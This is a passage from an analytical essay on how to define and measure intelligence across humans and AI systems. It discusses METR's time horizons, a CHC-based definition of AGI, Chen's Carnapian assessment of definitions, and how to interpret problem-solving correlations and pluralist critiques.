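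A horizon of 4 hours refers to how long a person would need. The model may finish in ten minutes.

METR uses the curve that item response theory applies to exam questions, without the term for guessing. It replaces a question's difficulty with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, and represents the model's ability as the logarithm of its time horizon. The method therefore assumes that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for machines.

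METR found that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the assumption is reasonable for its tasks, but it isn't true in general. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 small multiplications and a lot of adding up, and a calculator does it instantly. Suppose a model solves every task of one kind and no others, whatever their length. If that kind makes up 80% of the 1-hour tasks and 20% of the 16-hour tasks, the fitted curve gives a horizon of exactly 4 hours. That horizon comes entirely from the mix of tasks, because length has no effect on whether this model succeeds.

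Using human time as a unit needn't make machines' scores depend on how closely they resemble people, just as a foot can measure a table despite being named after a body part. If everyone worked at half speed, every model's horizon would double, and the order of the models would stay the same. The order could change if people became slower at only some tasks. Suppose one model is better at writing code and another at proving theorems. Timing the tasks with mathematicians who program slowly would make the coding tasks count as longer, which would favour the first model. Timing them with programmers who struggle with proofs would favour the second. A task that no person can do has no human time, so it can't be placed on the scale.

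### A human model and a test for anything

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) keeps the human standard. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from correlations between people's results on many tests. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow skills at the bottom. The paper uses ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score.

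One advantage of this is that nobody could mistake the score for a species-neutral quantity. Another is that it reveals gaps. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory would score 90%, but its profile would show that it forgets everything it learns. On the other hand, a system a thousand times better than any human at mathematics gets the same 10% for it as one that just reaches the required level. The abilities that distinguish people from one another also need not be the ones that distinguish machines. Chollet thinks AI researchers should learn from human testing, but he warns against treating such lists of abilities as a strict template, because psychologists still argue about them and they may be too centred on humans.

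*Universal psychometrics*, a programme that Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and a colleague set out in 2014, has the opposite aim of measuring the mental abilities of any system, including animals and machines that can't read a question or agree to take a test. Its main ideas, found in the C-test and the anytime test, remove the human unit and most of the human content. The designers must then choose environments and weights without a human model to guide them. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid that difficulty only by accepting the human model's list and choosing to give its parts equal weight.

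### Chen's comparison of definitions

A definition can leave humans out and still be unacceptable because it departs too far from what people mean by "intelligence". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for one that would allow fair comparisons between humans and AI, and judges the candidates by a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap called the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one *explication*. Zoologists did this when they replaced the old idea of a fish, which included whales, with one that excludes them. The new concept isn't true or false, but it can be more or less satisfactory. Carnap proposed four criteria:

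- Similarity: the new concept should apply in most cases where people used the old one.
- Exactness: its rules of use should be precise.
- Fruitfulness: it should help researchers to discover general laws. Chen checks this by asking whether one can test for it and whether the results carry over to the real world.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Chen applies these to six definitions of intelligence and finds a serious weakness in each:

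| Definition | Main weakness, according to Chen |
|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | A machine's score may not carry over to anything else |
| Solving complex problems | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
| Adapting to environments | Bacteria would count as intelligent |
| Learning efficiently | Children would outrank adults |
| Predicting accurately | Expecting rain doesn't explain taking an umbrella |

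Chen's own proposal fixes the last of these by defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction.

Defining intelligence as complex problem-solving gets top marks for simplicity and fits how AI researchers already use benchmarks. Chen considers the definition's lack of exactness its worst flaw, since a problem that is complex for one person may be simple for another or for a machine. Another objection is that the definition rewards strength and speed. Someone inside a powerful robot can solve more problems than before but is no more intelligent. And as systems improve, testers will need problems so hard that they don't know the answers.

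The objection about exactness applies to the everyday word "complex" and to much of the psychological research, but less to the formal accounts. Levin's Kt gives each series an exact difficulty once someone has chosen a reference machine. The robot objection no longer applies if the score is for the solver, because the person inside the robot is the same solver with a new body. The point about unknown answers is partly right, though some answers that are hard to find are easy to check.

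Chen is less fair to the definition based on learning. Chen says it presupposes unlimited data, but Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for every piece of relevant data it needs. Chen also objects that the definition would place humans far below today's AI systems, which can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly, although Chollet's formula gives no credit for speed.

Even if the second complaint doesn't apply to Chollet's formula, it depends on the assumption that a good definition must rank humans above machines. Carnap's criterion of similarity makes that assumption hard to avoid, because people formed the everyday concept of intelligence by comparing one another. But Carnap also allowed considerable departures from the old concept, and zoologists kept their definition of a fish even though it excluded whales. If similarity always took priority, we could never discover by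 measurement that a machine was more intelligent than people had assumed.

### What a correlation of 0.43 can show

To support the problem-solving definition, Chen cites a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem-solving. The figure comes from *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, a meta-analysis by Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015) of 47 studies with 13,740 participants. In a typical test of complex problem-solving, the participant runs a simulated business or town whose many variables affect one another and also change by themselves. The goals may be vague or conflicting.

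A correlation of 0.43 is moderate. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, about 64% of the people who are above average in one are above average in the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The scores share a little under a fifth of their variation.

The figure depends heavily on the test. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, report that the same meta-analysis found 0.58 for small artificial systems and 0.34 for realistic simulations. They suggest that this is because realistic simulations let people use what they already know about the subject, and because a single run is an unreliable measure. Unreliability alone can lower a correlation considerably. If luck matters so much in a simulation that people's scores on two runs correlate at only 0.5, while scores on two sittings of an IQ test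 correlate at 0.9, a true correlation of 0.64 between the simulation and the IQ test would appear as 0.43.

The moderate size of the correlation is therefore poor evidence for some psychologists' claim that complex problem-solving is a separate ability. Süß and Kretzschmar had 137 students run a simulated shirt factory and 152 others manage a simulated forest. Of the abilities in their intelligence test, only reasoning, especially with numbers, helped predict success. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence for a separate ability.

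The correlation also does not show that a single general ability lies behind both kinds of test. If people had thousands of small, unrelated mental skills, and each test drew equally on 100 of them, with 43 in common, the scores would correlate at 0.43.

*Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017) reports a much higher correlation, 0.86, across 691 occupations. This correlation is between experts' ratings of the importance of complex problem-solving in a job and the importance of *fluid ability*, which is roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It shows that experts think the same jobs need both, but it doesn't show whether people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

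These correlations were measured among people, so they don't show how the same abilities are related in machines. A correlation can differ from one population to another. Good runners are often decent swimmers because strong hearts and lungs help with both, but the fastest land vehicles usually sink in water. Sanghi and Dowe's program scored close to the human average on IQ tests, but it couldn't have run a shirt factory.

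### Whether there is one property to measure

The example of the unrelated skills leads to a deeper objection, that "intelligence" may not name a single property. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two camps. *Realists* hold that intelligence is one universal process in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. *Pluralists* hold that there are many processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in its own surroundings, so ranking different kinds of system is meaningless.

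The pluralists' example is the desert ant. It tracks how far and in which directions it has walked, and uses this to work out a straight line home. The method is excellent in a desert without landmarks but would be disastrous in a forest full of obstacles, where remembering landmarks works better. Pluralists ask what the single best method could be if each method is best in its own setting.

Realists reply that the ant and a human hiker use different methods for the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description human observers impose on the ant. Realists also point to physics, where a few universal laws produce enormous variety. Pluralists respond that this comparison assumes what it is supposed to prove, that intelligence has universal building blocks.

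Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

The pluralists are right that a formula for a total score doesn't prove that one property exists. Oldenburg and colleagues treat Legg and Hutter's weighted sum as an expression of realism, on the grounds that adding results from different environments implies that the results are comparable. But one can add unlike things for convenience. A decathlon score combines running, jumping and throwing without showing that a single ability underlies all three.

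Some comparisons are still meaningful, contrary to the pluralist conclusion. Ng mentions pigeons that learned in 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. One can compare a pigeon with a pathologist on those slides without deciding whether they use the same process or whether the pigeon understands what it is looking at. An engineer could likewise put the ant's method and a landmark method into identical robots and time their journeys home, first in a desert and then in a forest. The engineer has specified the problem, so it doesn't matter whether the ant itself has a problem called "path planning". The results would rank the methods in each place, but an overall ranking would require deciding how much weight to give each place.
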